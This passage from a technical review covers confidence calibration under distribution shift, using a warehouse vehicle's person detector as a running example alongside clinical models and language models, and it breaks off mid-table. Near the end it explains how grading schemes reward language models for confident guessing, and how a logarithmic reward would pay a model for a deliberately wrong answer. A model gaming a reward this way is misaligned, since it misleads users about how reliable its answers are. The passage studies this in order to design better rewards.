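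This result does not apply directly to the warehouse vehicle. Minderer and colleagues compared networks that declined the same share of cases, so only accuracy and ranking affected the comparison. The vehicle has a fixed threshold of 0.99, so it would accept more outputs if the scores rose overall.

### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. They can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image without further training by comparing it with the class names. Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP, an early vision-language model, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

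*M-PFT* (2026) measures calibration on four natural variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), black-and-white sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. The average ECE was 3.9% for zero-shot classification. It was 3.0% with prompt tuning, which adapts the model by learning a short addition to its text input, and 2.0% with the paper's variant of prompt tuning.

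These figures are far below some of the older ones. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) reports an ECE of 22.3% for the plain score of a ResNet-50 on the same kind of sketches. But the comparison favors the newer models. The *M-PFT* figures are averages over four datasets and cover only some of the classes. The ResNet was also trained only on ImageNet photographs, so sketches were new to it. A zero-shot model has been trained on a much wider range of images, and sketches may be familiar to it.

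Results vary more across other datasets. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), zero-shot classification had an average ECE of 4.4% over ten specialised datasets, but it ranged from 1.6% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, to 9.1% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

An average can also hide failures in other measures of uncertainty. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) tests multimodal models with sets of candidate answers that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. When the method was set up on one dataset and tested on another, the sets contained the right answer 92.8% of the time on average, but only 83% for two of the dataset pairs.

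The large calibration errors reported in 2019 are no longer a fair estimate for current image models. But a safety engineer can't assume that a model's calibration error will be small in a particular warehouse, because the published averages come from other images and differ several-fold between datasets.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Software can easily produce any number of altered images, and their labels are already known. Their value for a safety argument depends on whether calibration on them predicts calibration under natural shifts.

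Calibration results on ordinary test images predict the order of models on shifted images fairly well. Minderer and colleagues found that network families kept roughly the same relative positions on new photographs, artistic renditions and hard photographs as on ordinary ImageNet images. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was true on those three sets.

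The size of the error is much harder to predict. For a ResNet-50, the ECE was between 5.7% and 16.4% on half of the altered ImageNet sets in the table. Salvador and colleagues tested the same type of network on natural variants of ImageNet and found values both above and below this range. The ECE was 22.3% on sketches, and 3.2%, 4.9% and 8.8% on three versions of ImageNet-V2 that differ only in how the collectors selected the photographs. Small differences between the two studies mean little because they used different bins and different trained networks, but the differences here are large.

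Salvador and colleagues also tested whether altered images can stand in for natural ones. They pixelated labelled photographs at several strengths and, for each new dataset, picked the strength at which the network's mean confidence was closest to its mean confidence on the new images. They then fitted temperature scaling to the pixelated photographs. On sketches, this reduced ECE to 10.7%, from 16.1% with clean photographs. On the version of ImageNet-V2 with the largest error, it made little difference (4.4% instead of 4.8%).

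The approach failed on Office-Home, a set of 12 transfers between artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The average ECE was 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% from clean images. Two datasets can produce the same mean confidence but differ in accuracy, in which case a temperature that suits one is wrong for the other.

Nado and colleagues (2020), cited by Salvador and colleagues, used unlabelled new images to update the statistics a network uses to normalise its internal values. This improved accuracy on altered ImageNet images but reduced it on the natural images in ImageNet-V2.

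One reason for such differences is that blur and noise change an image's quality but not its content. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) describe a second type of change, which they call semantic shift, where a known kind of object looks unfamiliar or appears in an unusual situation. Their examples are an overturned truck and people in winter clothes when a pedestrian detector was trained on summer images. They note that removing noise or adding a backup sensor does not solve this problem.

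In the warehouse, blurred or darkened test images could represent a dirty lens or failing lamps, but not a new type of work clothing or a person crouching behind a trolley. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, similarly point out that it is hard in practice to train on enough kinds of alteration to cover real operating conditions. Altered images are therefore useful for comparing candidate models and identifying fragile ones, but an engineer who needs the actual calibration error has to measure it on images from the site.

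### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. A common rule, used in *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), counts a detection as correct if the class is right and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. ECE then compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct.

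In the paper, a detector trained on Sim10k, a set of computer-generated street scenes, was poorly calibrated on real street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. A detector trained on Cityscapes was significantly better calibrated on the same target data. This suggests that the first detector's poor calibration came from the mismatch between its training and test data rather than from the photographs being hard in general.

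Later studies cover more kinds of change. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) trains detectors on one street dataset and tests them on another recorded in a different place with different equipment, such as training on KITTI and testing on Cityscapes, or training on Cityscapes and testing on BDD100K. It also tests detectors in simulated fog, as does *Cal-DETR* (2023). Software adds the fog to clear photographs based on each object's distance from the camera, so these tests share some of the limits of other synthetic alterations.

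There are two more reasons for caution in applying such results to a person detector. The street-scene experiments in the first of these studies include only cars. Calibration error also covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a person it misses completely does not contribute to the error, and the miss rate again needs a separate measurement.

### Clinical prediction over years and between hospitals

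Medicine offers better evidence on natural shifts, because hospitals record what happened to each patient and researchers can track a model's performance for years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues built models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in US hospitals for military veterans. They used admissions from 2003 to build the models and tested them on admissions up to 2012.

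The models' ranking of patients by risk remained fairly stable. Throughout the period, if one patient developed the injury and another did not, the first had the higher predicted risk in about 75% of such pairs. But all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% at the end would have overestimated it by about a quarter.

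The same paper gives a larger example, EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The ratio of predicted to observed risk therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.7. The predictions rose because patients had more of the risk factors in the model, yet a smaller share of them died. This suggests that the relation between risk factors and death had changed, as well as the mix of patients.

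It is unclear which types of model drift least. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, compared drift in seven methods for predicting death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers mortality and kidney injury, reports that every method continued to rank patients well but lost calibration, and that random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

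A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, reports the opposite for a study of hospital readmissions, based on the calibration slope, which measures how strongly actual risk rises with predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that predictions are too extreme. On later patients, logistic regression had a slope of about 1, while tree-based models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. The two sets of results concern different outcomes and hospitals, and together they give little reason to choose a model type for its supposed resistance to drift.

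A model's calibration can worsen as soon as the model is used at another hospital. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tests a model for a form of thyroid cancer that does not respond to radioactive iodine. At an outside hospital, the model's ranking of patients was still excellent, scoring almost 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 61% as many cases occurred as the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.304. At that slope, a tenfold difference between two patients' predicted odds corresponds to only about a twofold difference in their actual odds.

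Ranking can also worsen when the data change. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sold a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed coefficients, while the second learns from each hospital's data.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version of a proprietary sepsis prediction model found ranking values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found values from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version, in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. Local training may explain the improvement, although the studies also covered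 different hospitals. The second version still had a high rate of false alarms.

A measurable loss of calibration does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium and found that their ranking stayed stable over the years, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The shift did not affect the models' clinical utility, which weighs useful interventions against unnecessary ones. In a system with a threshold, a change in the scores matters only if it changes which cases cross the threshold or how many of those cases are wrong.

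### Three cases at a fixed threshold

These results include three different situations, though studies often describe them all as a loss of calibration. Accuracy and confidence can fall together, accuracy can fall while confidence stays high, or calibration can worsen while accuracy holds. The warehouse vehicle would behave very differently in each. The first row of the table repeats the original example, and the other rows use invented numbers. All counts are per 1,000 crossings, 10 of which have a person present.

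| Situation | Accepted as clear | Mean confidence when accepted | False clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 900 | 0.998 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy and confidence both fall | 600 | 0.996 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy falls, confidence does not | 900 | 0.998 | 6 |
| Accuracy holds, confidence rises | 950 | above 0.999 | 3.1 |

Suppose some lamps fail and the camera model becomes less accurate, but its confidence falls to match. More "clear" outputs now have a confidence below 0.99, so the vehicle slows down at 400 crossings instead of 100, and the main drawback is lost time. The accepted outputs are still calibrated, with an error rate of 0.4%. If calibration holds above the threshold, the accepted error rate cannot exceed 1%, however dim the images become.

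The zero-shot results in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* come close to this pattern. Accuracy was 94.1% on Caltech101 and 35.9% on a set of aircraft types, but ECE on the aircraft was 6.6%. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so on the aircraft it was at most 42.5%. A system with a high confidence threshold would have rejected most of those outputs.

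Suppose workers start wearing grey clothing that blends into the floor, and the model misses more of them without its confidence falling. The vehicle still accepts 900 crossings, but it now misses 6 of the 10 people at full confidence instead of 1.8. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern in a text classifier with temperature scaling. They gave it messages from 10 newsgroups it was not trained on, so none of its classes could be right. Its scores were hardly less certain than on familiar text.

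In the last row, a replacement camera produces images with higher contrast, which multiplies all the logits by 1.5 without changing any output. But an output whose confidence was 0.956 now has a confidence of 0.99 and passes the threshold. If this adds 50 accepted crossings and the model is wrong on 2.5% of them, there are 1.25 more false clears. If the new camera had reduced the logits instead, the vehicle would only have slowed down more often.

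Clinical drift resembles this last situation, although the studies measured stability in ranking rather than accuracy. Most of the models overestimated risk, so with a fixed threshold they would flag too many patients. Whether overestimating risk is safer depends on the decision. An unnecessary check for kidney injury does little harm, but a surgeon who relied on EuroSCORE might refuse an operation that the patient needs.

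With a fixed confidence threshold, the most dangerous case is when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't. The threshold protects the vehicle only by rejecting low-confidence outputs, and the model makes the new errors with high confidence. When accuracy holds and confidence rises, the threshold lets through more of the errors the model was already making, but the model makes no additional ones.

A fall in accuracy alone is also the hardest to notice in operation. In the other two situations, the share of accepted crossings changes from 90% to 60% or 95%, and an engineer could see this in the vehicle's records without knowing which outputs were right. When only accuracy falls, that share and the mean confidence stay the same, so only labelled images or an incident would reveal the problem.

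ECE gives little warning of rare dangers, and it can even improve as accuracy falls if the model was underconfident to begin with. ConvNeXt, one of the underconfident networks Hekler and colleagues tested, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a mean confidence of about 77%. If a shift reduced its accuracy to 77% and left its confidence scores unchanged, its ECE could fall almost to zero while the share of wrong outputs rose from 14% to 23%.

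## Why does calibration fail under shift, and can it be guaranteed?

Calibration depends on the data distribution as well as the model. Salvador and colleagues write the true probability behind a score as c(x; p, f), where x is the input, f is the model and p is the distribution of inputs and labels. The score depends only on x and f, so if p changes, the true probability can change while the score stays the same.

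*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients in two hospitals a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and in the other 95% are. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data but miscalibrated in both hospitals.

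### Label shift

When only the class frequencies change, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect on a calibrated score. Write s for the camera model's confidence in "clear". The odds that a person is present at a crossing with score s are

P(person | s) / P(clear | s) = [P(s | person) / P(s | clear)] × [P(person) / P(clear)]

The first factor on the right compares how often the score s occurs with and without a person. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on how common people are. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that label shift leaves the first factor unchanged. The model's output depends on the label only through the image, and the images typical of each class stay the same. Therefore

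new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose people are now present at 10% of crossings instead of 1%. The prior odds of a person rise elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. For a "clear" output at 0.998, the odds of a person rise from 0.002/0.998, or about 0.0020, to 0.022, so the output is now right about 97.8% of the time.

The accepted outputs change in the same way. On test data, the vehicle accepts 1.8 of the 10 crossings with a person (18%) and 898.2 of the 990 empty ones (90.7%). At the busier site, 100 of every 1,000 crossings have a person. The vehicle accepts 18 of these and about 816.5 of the 900 empty ones, so the accepted share falls from 90% to about 83.5%. The error rate among accepted outputs rises from 0.2% to 18/834.5, or about 2.2%, but their mean confidence is still about 0.998.

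The model still misses 18% of the people it should flag, but there are now ten times as many of them, so it produces ten times as many false clears.

An output at the acceptance threshold of 0.99 used to be right 99% of the time and is now right only 90% of the time. These percentages are the shares of empty crossings at the two sites, because a score of 0.99 meant that the image gave no evidence either way. To keep the error rate at the threshold at 1%, the engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 0.9991.

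The same shift makes the "person" outputs underconfident. The odds that a "person" output at 0.6 is correct rise from 1.5 to 16.5, so it is now right 94% of the time. If people became rarer instead, the "clear" outputs would be underconfident and the "person" outputs overconfident.

### Concept shift

Concept shift can break calibration even when the images and scores stay the same. Suppose that at 5 of every 1,000 crossings, the vehicle accepts a "clear" output while a worker stands just outside the painted lines. If the site then starts counting these workers as people at the crossing, those 5 outputs become false clears, raising the total from 1.8 to 6.8 per 1,000 crossings. The error rate among accepted outputs rises from 0.2% to about 0.8%.

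There is no general formula for the new probability, because it depends entirely on which labels changed. The problem does not appear in the vehicle's records, as is the case whenever only accuracy falls.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the image stays the same. If a model's score equalled this probability for every image, the model would stay calibrated for any mix of familiar images. But calibration only requires scores to be right on average across images with the same score, and a new mix of images can change that average.

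Suppose the model gives all accepted images a confidence of 0.998. Of these images, 90% are bright, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 10% are dim, with an error rate of 1.1%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.1% = 0.2%, so the confidence is calibrated. If lamps fail and half of the accepted images are dim, the overall error rate rises to 0.6%, even though the error rate for each kind of image is unchanged.

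The model could also receive images unlike any in the source data (the data from the original distribution). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) excludes this case from its definition of covariate shift by requiring that every input the model receives in operation could also have occurred in the source data. For an image outside that range, the confidence score depends on how the network extrapolates.

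### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks approach full confidence on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that scaling up almost any input to such a network far enough brings its confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

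The proof uses the fact that each unit is linear on either side of zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit follows a straight line:

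z_k(αx) = α × slope_k + constant_k

As α grows, the logit with the steepest slope exceeds the others by a widening margin, so the confidence in its class approaches 1. For example, if the gap between two logits is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because with a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches the same value when α is twice as large. An acceptance threshold does not help either, because these outputs pass it.

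The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar units, but not Vision Transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

The theorem's most restrictive condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images. It is more relevant to a model whose inputs are distances, because a software error that supplied them in millimetres instead of metres would make them all a thousand times larger.

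Hein and colleagues also found the effect within the valid range of pixel values. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and scaled up images of random noise until its confidence reached 99.9%, which required a median scaling factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. Training the network to have low confidence on noise reduced this share to 3.4%, but with the same training, the share was 50.2% for a network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers.

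A warehouse camera is unlikely to capture random noise. The effect was milder for real photographs of unfamiliar objects. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 0.95 on its own test images.

By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal confidence far from those examples. With two classes, the confidence would be about 0.5, so the vehicle would slow down. This is safer, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because most of the unfamiliar crossings might still be clear.

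### The limits of unlabelled data

A new site usually supplies plenty of images but no labels. Garg and colleagues prove that such data cannot determine a classifier's accuracy without an assumption about the shift. This holds even if an engineer knows the full source distribution, labels included, and the exact distribution of inputs at the new site. That knowledge determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if it also fixes the probability of each label given each input there. If two different sets of probabilities are possible, some classifier has a different error rate under each, and the engineer can't tell which rate is correct.

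This also rules out a general guarantee of calibration. If some procedure guaranteed calibrated scores on every new distribution, the mean confidence would always equal the accuracy. The engineer could then measure accuracy without labels after all, because computing the mean confidence doesn't require them.

Garg and colleagues also show that it is not enough to know that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift. The same unlabelled data can result from both, with different error rates. To see this in the warehouse, suppose for simplicity that all accepted images look alike and all other images look alike. The engineer sees that the accepted share has fallen from 90% to 83.5%. There are two possible explanations, with these results per 1,000 crossings:

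| Explanation | Crossings with a person | Accepted as clear | False clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: people are more common | 100 | 835 | 18 |
| Covariate shift: the other kind of image is more common | 15 | 835 | 1.7 |

In the second row, a person is present in 0.2% of the accepted images and 8.2% of the others, the same rates as on the test data. The images and scores are identical in both rows, but the number of false clears differs by a factor of more than ten. Counting the people at the crossings would show which row applies, but that is a form of labelling.

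Garg and colleagues used a network's mean confidence after temperature scaling to estimate its accuracy on new data. The estimate was wrong by an average of 6.0 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, and by 29.9 points on one dataset where the known classes contained new types of object. Their own method sets a threshold so that the share of source outputs below it equals the source error rate, then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of outputs below that threshold. This reduced the two estimation errors to 0.8 and 18.3 points. The method still fails badly on one kind of shift, as the theorem implies any method must.

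Earlier work reached similar conclusions about domain adaptation, learning to classify data from a new distribution with labels only from the old one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift does not guarantee success, even if the two input distributions are also similar or if some single classifier has low error on both. They also describe pairs of tasks whose available inputs look the same, where weighting the training data to resemble the new inputs greatly helps one task and seriously harms the other.

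Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, and for camera images that set is enormous. These results are about learning a classifier, so they apply to calibration only indirectly.

### Known density ratios

Some assumptions do give a guarantee. Under covariate shift, the engineer can calculate the new error rate from the old labelled data by weighting each case by the density ratio w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), which measures how much more common such inputs have become:

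new error rate = average over old cases of w(x) × (1 if the output is wrong, 0 if it is right)

In the example with failing lamps, bright images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and dim images get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 0.6%, which is the correct rate after the shift. Applying the same weights to the cases at each score gives the new accuracy at that score.

The ratio is easy to find for two kinds of lighting but not for whole images. Lipton and colleagues note that earlier work often estimates such ratios with kernel methods, which perform poorly on high-dimensional data. Large weights also amplify sampling noise. In a test set of 10,000 accepted images, only 1,000 would be dim, with about 11 errors among them, and each of those errors would count five times.

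Unlabelled images can show that the inputs have changed, and whether some of them have no counterpart in the old data, but they cannot confirm the guarantee's assumption that the probability of each label given the image has stayed the same.

### Pure label shift

If only the class frequencies have changed, the engineer can estimate them from the model's outputs at the new site. The vehicle accepts 18% of crossings with a person and 90.7% of empty ones. If it now accepts 83.5% overall, the share q of crossings with a person must satisfy

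0.18 × q + 0.907 × (1 − q) = 0.835

This gives a q of about 10%, and Bayes' rule then gives the corrected confidence. Lipton and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate converges to the true frequencies as the amount of data grows, even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated. Two of their conditions are easy to check on labelled source data: every class must occur there, and the model's outputs must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution.

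The remaining condition is that the shift is label shift. Lipton and colleagues consider this reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an outbreak of pneumonia, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray. A person at a crossing similarly causes the pixels in the image, but if the number of people changes, their appearance could easily change too.

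For example, suppose the extra workers wear grey clothing, and the vehicle now accepts 60% of crossings with a person instead of 18%. With people at 10% of crossings, it accepts about 87.7% overall. An engineer who assumed pure label shift would conclude that people were present at 4.2% of crossings and expect about 8 false clears per 1,000 crossings, when the actual number would be 60.

The assumption of pure label shift is partly testable. If it holds, the histogram of scores at the new site must be a weighted average of the histograms for empty and occupied crossings in the test data. If no weighting fits, the assumption is false. But a good fit does not prove it, because a different kind of shift could produce the same histogram.

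### Bounded shift

Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the distribution has changed. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. On test data, false clears occur at 0.18% of crossings. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of images and labels is at most 0.01, false clears can occur at no more than 1.18% of crossings, and the accepted error rate cannot exceed about 1.3%.

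Such bounds are often loose because they hold for every kind of shift within the limit. When the share of crossings with a person rises from 1% to 10%, the distance is 0.09, and the bound would allow false clears at up to 9.18% of crossings, about five times the actual 1.8%.

A particular limit is also hard to justify. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound on the error of a newly trained classifier that includes both the distance between the input distributions and the average change in the labelling rule. Unlabelled images provide evidence only about the distance. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) proposes a different measure, the discrepancy distance, designed for any loss function. But a guarantee for a particular warehouse would still need a reason to believe that the labelling rule there has not changed too much.

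### Calibration across many training domains

Engineers can avoid assuming a particular shift by collecting labelled data from many sites and requiring the model to be calibrated at each one. Wald and colleagues point out that such a model is also calibrated on any mixture of those sites. For example, if the camera model's scores were calibrated separately for bright and dim images, failing lamps could not make it overconfident just by increasing the share of dim images.

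Guaranteeing calibration at sites that are not mixtures of the old ones requires more assumptions. Wald and colleagues distinguish features whose relation to the label is stable across sites from those whose relation varies. In their lung cancer example, infections visible on a chest X-ray are stable evidence, but the marks technicians put on the X-rays vary from hospital to hospital.

Calibration under shift has been proved for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If there are n unstable features and the classifier is calibrated at more than 2n sufficiently different sites, it cannot be using any of them, so it is calibrated at every site that fits the same model. With 50 unstable features, this would require data from more than 100 sites.

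Labelled data makes it easy to check calibration at each training site, but it is not easy to check whether a new site fits the model. The theorem assumes that the overall frequency of each class is the same at every site, so it does not cover a warehouse where people are ten times as common. More generally, Wald and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables and that the site does not directly affect the label, which excludes the new rule about painted lines. They acknowledge that their proofs apply only to linear models with unlimited data, and describe the proofs as motivation for the method rather than a full justification.

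In their experiments with neural networks, training for calibration at several hospitals raised a tumour detector's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. In another test, colour helped to identify handwritten digits in the training data but was misleading in the test data. Across 300 models, those with lower average ECE on the training domains tended to be more accurate on the test data (correlation −0.92). Both results concern accuracy, so they do not establish that the scores were calibrated on the new data.

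### Labels from the new site

Ovadia and colleagues note that engineers can directly measure how well confidence matches accuracy if they have enough independent labelled cases from the new distribution. Even a modest sample can reveal a large change. Among 300 accepted crossings, the engineers would expect 0.6 false clears at the original error rate of 0.2%, but 6.5 if people were present at 10% of crossings. Confirming that the rate is still that low would take a much larger sample, and the result would apply only until the site changed again.

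## Are language models' confidence statements calibrated?

The models discussed so far choose from a fixed set of classes and give the choice a score. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and people use "confidence" for several signals from it. Geng and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), sort these signals into four kinds. Suppose a warehouse technician asks a language model why a vehicle keeps braking.

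A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax over all possible next tokens. If the prompt lists four possible faults as (A) to (D), the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in fault B. Without a list, the probability is hard to interpret because it is split among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "worn brake pads" and "the pads have worn down".

Researchers can ask a model in a second prompt whether the answer it just generated is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true" as a confidence score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

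Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. It is the easiest signal to get from a commercial model, since many providers do not show users token probabilities.

Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If the technician asks the model 20 times and 14 answers are that the brake pads are at fault, the confidence is 0.7. This method requires 20 runs, and someone must decide which phrasings mean the same thing.

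Once each answer is labeled right or wrong, engineers can score all four signals with ECE, the Brier score and the ranking measure, as *CALIBER* (2026) does for stated confidence.

The signals can also contradict each other. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named a brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it did not know when the prompt began with a question about whether it knew the answer. A good result for one signal is therefore weak evidence about another.

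### Early findings on familiar and new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models had well-calibrated token probabilities, and calibration improved with model size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples and better calibrated when it contained 20.

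Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They generated 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and used the share that were right as the training target. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. The table shows how the largest model did on other tasks, with and without training on them:

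| Task | Ranking, trivia only | Ranking, all four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions almost as well as the model trained on all four tasks, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On the passages, its Brier score was 0.431, which is worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored. Predictions on new tasks were mostly too low, but on school mathematics problems, which were new to both models, training on more tasks turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

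### The effect of post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse.

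Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own models. Dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this adjustment could not fix.

Agreement among samples can also be a miscalibrated measure of confidence. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even with one billion parameters or fewer. The proposed explanation is that a base model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. Post-training can break this calibration, and so can step-by-step reasoning, because the answer may then depend on steps the model has not yet generated.

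Post-training affects some confidence signals more than others, and calibration also varies between post-trained models. Tian and colleagues (2023), cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when the models gave their answers to medical exam questions a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and its predecessor GPT-3.5 only 55%.

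### Why training can reward confident guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of p, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

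They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so "I don't know" is better.

The training objective for base models, by contrast, favours calibration. If a model gave likely-looking texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score on the objective. But Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated base model must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

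Their argument explains why a model guesses instead of declining to answer, but not why it would state 95% confidence in a guess. A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on the stated percentage, so it gives the model no reason to state an accurate one.

### Rewards based on proper scores

Damani and colleagues include the percentage in the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

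c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is correct. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 100% gives an expected reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36. When the stated confidence equals p, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

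Not every proper score has this second property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the evidence was sometimes incomplete. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science:

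| Test data | Training | Accuracy | Ranking | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six other datasets | Reward for correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
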